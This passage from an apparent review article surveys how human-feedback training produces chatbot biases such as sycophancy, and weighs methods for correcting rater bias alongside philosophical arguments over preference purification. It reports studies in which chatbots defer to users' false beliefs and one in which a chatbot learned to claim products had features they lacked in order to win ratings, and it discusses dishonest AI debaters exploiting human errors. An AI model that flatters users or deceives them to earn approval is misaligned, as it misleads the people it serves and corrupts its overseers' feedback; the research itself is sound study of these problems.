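Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. According to 404 Media, they suggest that the intuitions of ordinary people and of developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". But annotators who have no yes–no bias can't simply have passed it on. They may have preferred cautious answers, many of which happened to begin with "no", or the bias may have come from the choice of example answers.

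Models also judge character from faces. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o's judgments of competence depended on people's faces more than human judgments did. Having to choose between two options largely explained the sad-face network's bias, but it did not explain this effect, which remained when GPT-4o could answer on a nine-point scale. The researchers had told the model to go with its instincts when unsure, which may have made the effect larger than in ordinary use.

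### Ratings or earlier training

Observing a finished chatbot cannot show where it picked up a bias. Before it learns from comparisons, it learns to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining) and usually to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Pretraining text is full of people agreeing with one another.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. The table shows how often the models were sycophantic, averaged over the three. In the first test, users argued against a correct answer about mathematics or medicine. In the second, users described their views and asked for the model's opinion, so a model that ignored those views would score about 50% if they were evenly balanced. The third measured how much the models protected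 the self-image of people who asked for personal advice.

| Behaviour | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After training on comparisons | As released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Training on comparisons increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the increase in the other two behaviours came before this training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame than users' preferences. They also identified a pattern in each model's activations that is associated with sycophancy, and found that the datasets that activated it most were all collections of example answers.

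Despite this evidence, human ratings may still contribute to the biases in released models. Example answers often come from older chatbots, which may have learned from ratings. Some of the comparisons did not reflect human judgment. For OLMo 3, one of the three models, Blank and colleagues found that about half of the data treated a larger model's answers as better than a smaller one's. A developer that rewards a model for thumbs-up ratings from millions of users, as OpenAI did, also applies a pressure that these open models never faced.

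Researchers have also disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic at all. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs the model's initial confidence. For a correct answer and the wrong one that the user suggests, they define

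lead = ln(probability of the correct answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it.

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 1.5. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 80% and the suggested wrong answer 10% has a lead of 2.1 and will keep its answer. A less confident model, at 50% and 25%, has a lead of 0.7 and will switch. The user influenced both models equally, but a count of changed answers would make only the second look sycophantic. Chatbots are usually more confident than the pretrained models they come from, so such counts can understate how much they defer.

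Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of models from five families, and found that deferring to a claim in the question and giving way in conversation had different origins. All the pretrained models deferred to a claim that came with the question, and deferred more to a professor than to someone who is usually wrong. Later training changed the strength of this effect but not the order of the sources. When the user merely objected to an answer, the pretrained models mostly kept it, while every later version dropped it more often than its pretrained original did, however confident the model had been. If the user named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up confident answers about as readily as uncertain ones.

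This result differs from the top row of the table, where the pretrained models gave up their answers most often, because users in the two studies pushed back in different ways. Yang and colleagues' users offered alternatives, arguments and citations, which are the kind of claims that pretrained models defer to. Blank and colleagues' users only objected, and OLMo gave in to them more after training on comparisons.

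The first behaviour is partly reasonable, because a professor's opinion, or even a user's "I think the answer is B", is some evidence for B. The second is harder to defend, because a bare objection contains little information and should matter least when the model's confidence in its answer is high. This second behaviour comes from training after pretraining, but the cause need not be annotators who like being agreed with.

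Ratings may also leave an existing bias in place. Sharma and colleagues point out that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed any that was present at the start.

### Error or taste

Knowing exactly where a bias came from would not show whether it was a mistake. Suppose readers choose a 400-word answer over a 200-word one 60% of the time. Some may want the detail, while others may take length as a sign of care and would have been better off with the short answer. Both groups' votes look the same. Numbered lists raise the same difficulty, since they can make instructions easier to follow or make thin advice look organised. Developers can remove the effect of length statistically, but doing so treats it as an error.

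Some ratings can be checked against a standard that does not depend on taste. Hosking and colleagues could check the facts that crowdworkers had misjudged, and contradictory advice is wrong whatever the right advice would be. But the same crowdworkers' higher ratings for assertive answers might reflect a reasonable preference for direct prose. Broukhim and colleagues showed that people value length less when they have to listen to the whole answer, but that doesn't mean the listeners are right. The listeners may be impatient, or the readers may be rating text that they only skimmed.

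Warmth is a harder case still, because someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want comfort rather than advice, and may know that comfort is all they are getting. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This assumes people judge a conversation better later than at the time. That is often plausible, but in the cold-water experiment most people chose the trial with more pain because of their later judgments.

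Tests of cognitive biases similarly assume a standard of unbiased judgment and measure departures from it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 such tests on 20 models, covering 30 biases. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many of these biases are useful shortcuts, so anyone who wants to remove them must first decide which ones a model should keep. One standard it considers is how well a bias works in practice. That standard favours keeping the bias of a rater who trusts complex answers because they usually contain fewer errors, but removing the bias of one who trusts confident answers.

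## Tests of methods for correcting the bias

Developers who have decided that a bias is a mistake can try to correct it by changing what a model learns from existing ratings or by changing how people rate. Both approaches have had some success, mostly where the developers had another source of information about the right answers.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to keep such errors out of a reward model by giving every comparison its own β. An AI judge estimates D, the probability that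 the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β was 0.95 when D was 0.3 and only 0.05 when D was 0.5.

As with the finned line, no single β can correct a biased majority, but a separate β for each annotator can. Suppose three annotators choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound answer. With β at 1 for everyone, the biased answer scores 1.1 higher. With β at 0.05 for the three and 0.95 for the one, the sound answer scores 2.5 higher. The sound answer scores higher whenever its supporter's β is more than three times that of the others.

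Horter and colleagues used tests of 29 biases, which Malberg and colleagues had written for language models. They reduced each question to one sound and one biased answer, and simulated annotators who chose the biased answer more often. They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the resulting rewards. The table shows how often the model gave the sound answer to new questions. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

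| Biased labels for each sound label | β fixed at 1 | Separate β for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the middle row, a quarter of the labels were sound, but with β fixed the model gave almost no sound answers, because strong optimisation suppresses minority views. Lower fixed values and random values of β did no better. The correction did not noticeably harm the model's performance on a separate test of truthfulness.

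How well the correction works depends on the judge's accuracy. It added over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but at most one point for the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the judge is right with probability a, and the comparisons it flags are given no weight. The sound label then survives with probability a, and each of the three biased labels with probability 1 − a. The sound answer has more weight on average only if a is greater than 3(1 − a), so the judge must be right more than 75% of the time. With five biased labels, the threshold rises to 83%. This fits the data, since the judge was less than 80% accurate on every bias where the correction achieved almost nothing.

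Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates a noisy judge. They found that the changes to β still helped more than they hurt when added random errors left the judge right only 57% of the time. But they recalculated β without training new models, and by the rough calculation above, a judge that inaccurate could not overcome a three-to-one majority.

For some biases, the judge consistently misidentified which answer was biased, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these biases and reverse the judge's verdicts on them. They also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ.

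Because every question had the same mix of labels, the simulated annotators' labels gave no information about which answer was sound, except that the majority was always wrong. Everything the model learned about soundness therefore came from the judge. With equal numbers of biased and sound labels, the model gave the sound answer 82.7% of the time, close to the judge's own accuracy of 82.2%. The experiment shows that a good judge can override bad labels, but it does not show that combining the two is better than using the judge alone. Real annotators are right about some questions and wrong about others, so their labels would give the method more information.

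The judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. In a smaller test with 205 questions, the researchers also lowered β for every label on a question that seemed likely to provoke bias. The trained model gave sound answers 9.4% of the time, about the same as with no correction, because the change weakened the sound labels as much as the biased ones.

The method can reduce the weight of a label but can't reverse it. If 69 of 100 customers choose the finned line and 31 choose the plain one, the plain line will score higher once β for the 69 is less than 45% of β for the 31. If all 100 choose the finned line, it will score higher for any positive β. The method is therefore better suited to errors that some annotators avoid than to an illusion that everyone shares. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's stated choices risks being paternalistic.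 An AI that can spot people's biases could also be used to exploit them.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for sycophancy alone. When a user holds a false belief, it subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees:

corrected score = r(y) − λA(y).

Here A(y) is again 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other. The aim is a model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than it did before training, but otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. They proved that exactly one model fits this description, and that training produces it if

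λ = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / η),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(ηr) of agreeing and correcting answers.

In the muscle example, where agreeing answers all score 0.20 higher, λ is 0.20 at any η and cancels the advantage. The penalty is harder to set when scores vary. In the earlier case, corrections scored higher on average, but one agreeing answer in a hundred scored 2. There, λ is 0 at η = 1 and 0.88 at η = 5. An engineer who looked only at average scores would conclude that no penalty was needed.

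The penalty keeps sycophancy at its original level but does not reduce it, so a chatbot that agreed with the user half the time before training will still do so afterwards. Finding a different λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising.

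Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, such as an AI judge or a probe. This is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief through tone or omission. Suppose the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers in the muscle example. The missed answers keep their advantage of 0.20, so training favours them, and the chatbot agrees 62% of the time at η = 10 and 86% at η = 20. Without the penalty, it agrees 88% and 98% of the time, so the penalty still helps, but it helps less as η grows and the chatbot learns to agree in ways the detector misses.

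Developers would also have to know which users are wrong, or the penalty would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with people who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the highest-scoring of several answers less sycophantic.

### Removing the effect of length and style

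People who rank chatbots face a similar problem, because a model can win comparisons by writing longer answers. AlpacaEval 2, which Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, used to compare their models, has an AI judge choose between answers. Its designers, Yann Dubois and colleagues, developed a way to control for length. The general approach is to add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

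log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + c × (length of A − length of B).

The comparisons determine both the models' scores, s_A and s_B, and the effect of length, c. The ranking then uses the win rate that the formula predicts for answers of equal length.

For example, suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, a log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are 200 words longer. If each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds, length accounts for 0.40 of the advantage and the adjusted win rate is almost exactly 50%. Style control works the same way, with extra terms for features such as headings, lists and bold text.

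The adjustment doesn't require anyone to know which answers are correct, but it assumes that length has no value in itself. If A's answers are longer because they include a warning that users need, A loses credit for the warning too. The right value of c also depends on the setting. Broukhim and colleagues found that length affected readers about 40% more than listeners, so a correction based on written answers would be too strong for a voice assistant. Correcting a ranking also doesn't change a model that has already learned to be wordy. To make a model less wordy, developers would have to make a similar adjustment to the reward before training.

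### Building human distortions into training

Some researchers put human distortions into training on purpose. They draw on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 to explain how people make risky choices. A bet with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 is worth $60 on average, but most people would accept much less than $60 to give it up. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size. They also give too much weight to extreme outcomes. A 20% chance of the top prize might feel like 30%, while a 60% chance of a middling prize might feel like 50%.

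Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on prospect theory. It needs only a label saying whether each answer is desirable, and it matched or outperformed methods that use comparisons between answers. The method defines an "outcome" as how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than a reference version of the model does. The researchers suggest that other popular training methods also work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making.

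*KTO* leaves out the distortion of probabilities, which Liu and colleagues added. They proved that a common technique for stabilising training, which limits the effect of any word whose probability has changed too much, is a special case of this distortion. Their "humanline" version applies such limits earlier in the calculation and regularly updates the reference model. With this version, a model with 8 billion parameters learned as much from a fixed set of answers as from answers it had just written, and training was more than six times faster.

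The gains are useful, but they are weak evidence that copying human perception caused them. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, not from the limits that represent distorted probabilities. The method also helped with mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong however people perceive it. Measuring how people misjudge the probabilities of a chatbot's answers directly was impractical, so Liu and colleagues assumed that people misjudge them as they misjudge the odds of winning money.

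These methods change how strongly training responds to different answers, not which answers people prefer, so they would not teach a chatbot that muscle turns into fat. But they are designed to increase the value of a model's behaviour as people perceive it, distortions included. Developers who wanted to serve people's undistorted judgments would try to remove those distortions.

### Training the raters

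Changing how people rate can prevent some problems from reaching the data. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, kept the learner's assumptions fixed and tried to get people to rate in line with them. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50.

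Suppose one three-move path picks up a coin while heading away from the destination, for a total of −2, and another heads straight for the destination, for a total of −3. The usual learning method assumes that people prefer the path with the higher total. Without instruction, people tend to judge a path by where it is heading or how good its decisions are, which is why Marklund and colleagues' learners treated means as ends.

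The researchers tried three ways to influence people's choices. Showing each path's total reward, or how far it fell short of the best possible play, moved choices strongly towards the measure shown. But this requires knowing the true rewards, which would make learning them unnecessary. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked, with ten people in each group. When participants learned a measure in one game and then rated another game, the training carried over for the simple total but not for the harder measure, perhaps because they were tired.

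The third method was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards judging by totals. Other wordings had effects too small to be clear, and one moved people towards a measure the researchers had not intended.

Getting people to judge the way the model assumes did not always help the learner. In one experiment, people who had learned to judge by totals did so more consistently, but the learner inferred the rewards less accurately from their choices. The researchers attribute this to the totals, which left too much about the rewards undetermined. They suggest deliberately asking different kinds of questions and combining the answers. For example, totals show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgments of decision quality show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

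None of this corrects a false belief. The participants had learned the true rewards before they rated anything, so the tests concerned only how they turned that knowledge into choices. Customers who learned to compare lines only by length would still choose the finned line, perhaps more consistently than before. To correct the error, they would need a ruler or training in how fins affect what they see.

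### Rating after the consequences

A person may rate advice highly because it sounds promising, then change their mind when they see the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating after showing the person what the advice would lead to. An AI simulates the consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

The main test was a shop in which a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so overpaying reduced the value.

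A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. When the model rated conversations as soon as they ended, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In one experiment the average rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value to customers fell to −0.71. When the model rated conversations after the simulated outcome, the average rating was 0.41 but the value to customers was 0.18.

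The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
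| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

This is stronger evidence than most tests of corrections provide, because real people chose products and the researchers could check the results. But the researchers assigned the shoppers' requirements, and the chatbots gave prepared answers. Immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the difference.

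The method works because it separates the rating from the chatbot's promises. Exaggerating a television's features makes a customer expect more, but it doesn't change what the simulator shows after the purchase. The simulator's mistakes don't reward exaggeration as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said. When the simulator was the chatbot's own model, which is weaker, the value to customers was still 0.12.

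Liang and colleagues also worked out how far ahead raters need to look. Suppose each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, and that the best and worst rewards in a step differ by R. If raters see N steps of consequences, the comparison between two conversations can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the limit is 9 when raters see only the conversation, 1.1 when they see 20 steps beyond it, and 0.05 when they see 50.

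This guarantee assumes that the simulated consequences are accurate and that people judge them well. In the shop, the true features were on record. If a simulator incorporated Alice's false belief that her supplement works, it would show her getting healthier, and her ratings would still favour the supplement. Shoppers who bought nothing also received no new information, so the method could not reveal that a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase. Hindsight can also be biased, as in the cold-water experiment.

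### Helping people check an answer

Another approach is to help evaluators find mistakes for themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple aids on questions about medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people chose between two answers, discussed the question with the AI, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer. Half of them had read the AI's arguments for both sides before the discussion. This group scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did seem to help when the AI was wrong, and people who read them moved less towards its answer overall.

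The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and outside evidence. Each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw the AI's answer and reasoning, and half also saw a list of AI-written questions to investigate. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert find the answer, so a better list might have worked.

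After looking for evidence online, both groups unexpectedly became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people noticed evidence for any part of the AI's reasoning and took it as support for the conclusion, which is a form of confirmation bias. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answer. Their average score was also 73%, but the two best scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment. The group was too small to show that seeing the answer lowered people's scores, but the possibility is worth testing.

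These findings cast doubt on a more hopeful result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the AI. This works while people know things that the AI does not, but it gives them no way to catch the AI's errors on questions they can't answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple aids they tested.

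### Debate when some human answers are wrong

More elaborate aids have two AIs debate in front of a human judge. The AIs break a difficult claim into smaller questions until they reach ones a person can answer. Asking each question several times corrects random mistakes in the answers, but a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards questions that people consistently get wrong.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-proposed the debate method in 2018, suggested a partial remedy in a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute. The remedy assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. One AI, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, attacks it. Before they argue, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer.

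If Alice's case depends on human errors, Bob can mark the questions people get wrong and correct the answers. He can also mark questions that people answer correctly and replace the answers with false ones, so Alice needs an argument that survives whatever he marks. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's claim depends on a chain of five answers, he can defeat it by changing one. If it depends on the majority of 25 separate answers that all support it, he can change only ten, and Alice still wins by 15 to 10. With perfect debaters, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any changes Bob is allowed to make, so a true claim that rests on a single observation will lose.

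Bob's rule would be far too long to write out, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob that answers "reliable" or "unreliable" for any question. The system can test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

A harder problem is deciding which set of questions ε is a share of. Suppose one in 200 everyday questions is about finned lines. People could be right about 99.5% of everyday questions and still be wrong about every question in a debate on finned lines. If ε is 1% of everyday questions, Bob can mark everything about finned lines. That removes the illusion, but it also lets him reject every true answer about them, so Alice can't prove anything on the subject. A comment on the post raised a similar worry about claims whose supporting evidence makes up a tiny part of all possible questions. Measuring ε against the questions that trained debaters ask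 would avoid this, but those debaters may have learned to seek out human errors, so the share of wrong answers could be much larger.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that teams of experts with more time could answer some of the questions more accurately, and comparing their answers with the original ones would give a rough estimate of how often people are wrong. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This gives the most protection that still allows useful progress, which may be less than developers need. The proposal is theoretical, and it is still unclear whether it would work with debaters of limited ability.

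### What each method has to know

The methods differ in what someone must already know before they can help.

| Method | What someone must already know | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate β for each rating | Which answer is biased, in most cases | Simulated annotators |
| Agreement penalty | Which users are wrong, and which answers agree with them | Proof, and tests of a similar penalty |
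| Length and style control | That length and style have no value in themselves | Use in rankings |
| Training raters | Which rule raters should follow | Small groups of people playing simple games |
| Hindsight ratings | What each choice would lead to | AI raters in training, then 200 shoppers |
| Two-sided arguments and research questions | Nothing beyond what the AI and the evaluator can find | 298 people, no overall gain |
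| Debate with rejected answers | How often people are wrong, and about which range of questions | Theory |

The methods with the largest measured gains had the most information about the truth. Horter and colleagues' judge could usually identify the biased answer, and Liang and colleagues' simulator could check a product's features. The aids that Recchia and colleagues tested added no independent information and didn't improve accuracy overall. This is only a rough pattern because the studies used different tasks and measures, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect it.

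Correcting a bias may not require outside information about every case. Twenty labelled examples were enough to show where Horter and colleagues' judge had the direction of a bias wrong. In the line shop, an engineer could measure a few dozen lines with a ruler, estimate how much the fins add to customers' judgments of length, and subtract that amount from their judgments of all the other lines. The correction would be imperfect because the illusion varies in size, and it would be wrong for the shopkeeper with the sign.

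## Arguments over when correction is justified

Correcting for the fins would help most customers but fail the shopkeeper with the sign. Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and economists and philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable. Some would leave people's reports alone. Others would reconstruct what people would want if they reasoned well, while a more cautious group would correct only clear mistakes. Still others would stop using preferences as the target.

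### Taking people at their word

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about how to combine conflicting ratings from many people, but it also covers whether developers should correct for biases at all. Correcting a bias requires a model in which the bias hides people's "true" values, and those values may not exist. The correction might also remove valuable information, and someone could abuse it to discard inconvenient feedback.

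Research on kidney allocation found that people can become indecisive when their answers will have moral implications. They may hesitate because both patients have a strong claim to the kidney, which is worth knowing before a machine makes the choice. An engineer who treats the indecision as noise and estimates which answer each person was closest to giving could lose that information.

Correction could be abused. Horter and colleagues used an AI judge to give suspect ratings a lower β, and a company could tell such a judge to treat complaints about its product as a negativity bias. The reward model would then learn almost nothing from the complaints. Auditors could have trouble catching this, because they can compare a dataset with what people said but not easily with what they supposedly meant.

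Leaving people's reports uncorrected also causes problems, as Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Ignorance or addiction leads people to choose things that harm them. Some people want to restrict how others live or see them fail. People who have had few opportunities often come to want less, so an assistant that learned from their choices would offer them the least.

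It may also be impossible to collect reports without influencing them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", imagine a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. The director can't give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because that depends on where she puts the food. Developers who write questions for annotators are in much the same position.

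### Reconstructing what people would want

Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the cafeteria director should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". This is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, which means reconstructing what a person would prefer without their reasoning errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden found the same idea in much of behavioural economics and criticised it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016).

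The case for purification is strongest when nobody can ask the person what they want. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past survey answers about hypothetical treatments contradict one another. In 2001 Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed fitting prospect theory to such answers to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses. The doctor would then set both distortions to zero and choose the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest. This method at least starts from the patient's values instead of the doctor's.

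Preference purification is also meant to be a mild form of paternalism. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrides a real wish, because the child does like chocolate. Someone who purifies preferences, by contrast, claims to leave people's goals alone and correct only how they pursue them.

Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always an error to correct. One of their examples is the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between gambles.

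| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Many people take the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, forbids this combination. Let u be the value to someone of $500,000 and U the value of $2,500,000, with nothing worth 0. The safer gamble is better in the first choice if

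u > 0.89u + 0.10U, or equivalently 0.11u > 0.10U,

which is also the condition for it to be better in the second. A consistent person would therefore take the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times.

Prospect theory can explain the usual pattern, because the step from 99% to certainty feels larger than the step from 10% to 11%. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's method would remove that feeling as if it were a mistake about the probabilities. But the experimenters state the probabilities, and Infante and colleagues point out that anyone who had just heard "1%" would repeat it correctly. People who make the Allais choices don't seem to have a false belief about anything, unlike customers who pick the finned line, who have a false belief about its length.

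The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, at first made the usual choices himself. He then thought about the gambles differently, switched to the safer gamble in the second choice, and felt that he had corrected an error. The theory requires one of the two choices to change but does not determine which, so someone else could have kept the second choice and changed the first.

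Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest procedure, which they call regularisation. Economists who model unemployment may have to assign a single home to someone who has two, and nobody treats that as a finding about where the person really lives. The doctor could likewise use a corrected model because she needs a consistent one, without claiming that it contains what the patient wanted all along. Developers of a value learner could do the same, but they would have to admit that they chose some of the resulting values themselves.

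### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test this picture, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise feels as Joe does. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If this doesn't settle which is better overall, he can take whichever is at the front without a mistake in reasoning, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

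Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent. In his example, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so it is reasonable to infer that he really prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, responded by describing a Joe who also values small pleasures and spontaneity. This Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would also have regretted settling for fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria. They also considered asking Joe which setting shows his true self, but his answer may depend on where he is when they ask.

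Any system that treats a later rating as the correct one has a problem when only the person's priorities have changed. In Liang and colleagues' shop example, records showed whether a television was suitable. No such record can show whether Joe's judgment at the mirror is more correct than his judgment at lunch, because he only cares more about his waistline than he did then.

The argument shows that hidden preferences need not exist, but it does not show that they never do. Infante and colleagues accept that households want to pay less for the same electricity, and that those who choose a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing have made a mistake. Hausman could also say that some people have the same regrets wherever they are.

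A later defence of purification avoids the inner agent by considering only whether a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit, but intends to take the cake. His purified preferences are those of the most similar possible Joe whose attitudes do not clash. This definition makes no assumptions about how his mind works, but it may not give a single answer, because Joe could remove the clash by giving up either the cake or his intention to stay healthy.

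The defence breaks such ties with widely shared views about what is good for people, including the view that health usually is. It can do so because it treats preferences as only one kind of evidence of a person's welfare. But the tie-breaker comes from people other than Joe. A system trained on his approval might break the tie the other way, since he would be easier to please if he stopped worrying about his health.

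### Wishes that have no precise form

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes a related objection while granting that rational people ought to have complete and consistent preferences. It doesn't follow that someone with vague wishes ought to have any particular set of them. For example, someone might compare three flats by counting their advantages:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
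|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Flat D beats flat C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. If an estate agent charged €100 for each change of mind, this person could pay €300 and end up with the flat they started with. That is a good reason to settle on a fixed order, but many orders would do, and their wishes may not favour any one of them. An assistant could save them the €300 by pointing out that their preferences run in a circle, without knowing which flat is best.

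Thoma warns that a purifier who insists on a precise answer will sometimes correct people who are doing nothing wrong. Someone who wavers between two flats and loses nothing by it is not acting against their own interests. The analyst may also use their own values to settle what the person's preferences leave open. Advocates of nudges tend to assume people really prefer the healthier snack, and some statistical methods impose a neutral attitude to risk. Thoma doesn't rule out such choices, but argues that they should be made openly and under democratic control.

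Fumagalli (2025) is more optimistic in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes between people's actual preferences, the informed preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgment, and the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. He defends only informed preferences as a standard of welfare. He argues that this standard needs no inner agent because it concerns information and consistency, not how a preference arose.

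Fumagalli also thinks that analysts can often work out these preferences. They can start from the choices that are consistent with one another and use other evidence as well. Eye-tracking shows whether someone looked at all the options, and factual questions show whether they understood them. If a person's willingness to pay for something changes with the wording, analysts may still be able to find lower and upper limits on it.

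Thoma could accept those limits, because she recommends methods that leave some comparisons undecided. She and Fumagalli therefore disagree less about principle than about how often the evidence narrows the range enough to be useful. For a value learner, this will vary by question, since a person's wish to pay less for electricity is much clearer than their taste in flats.

### Correcting only clear mistakes

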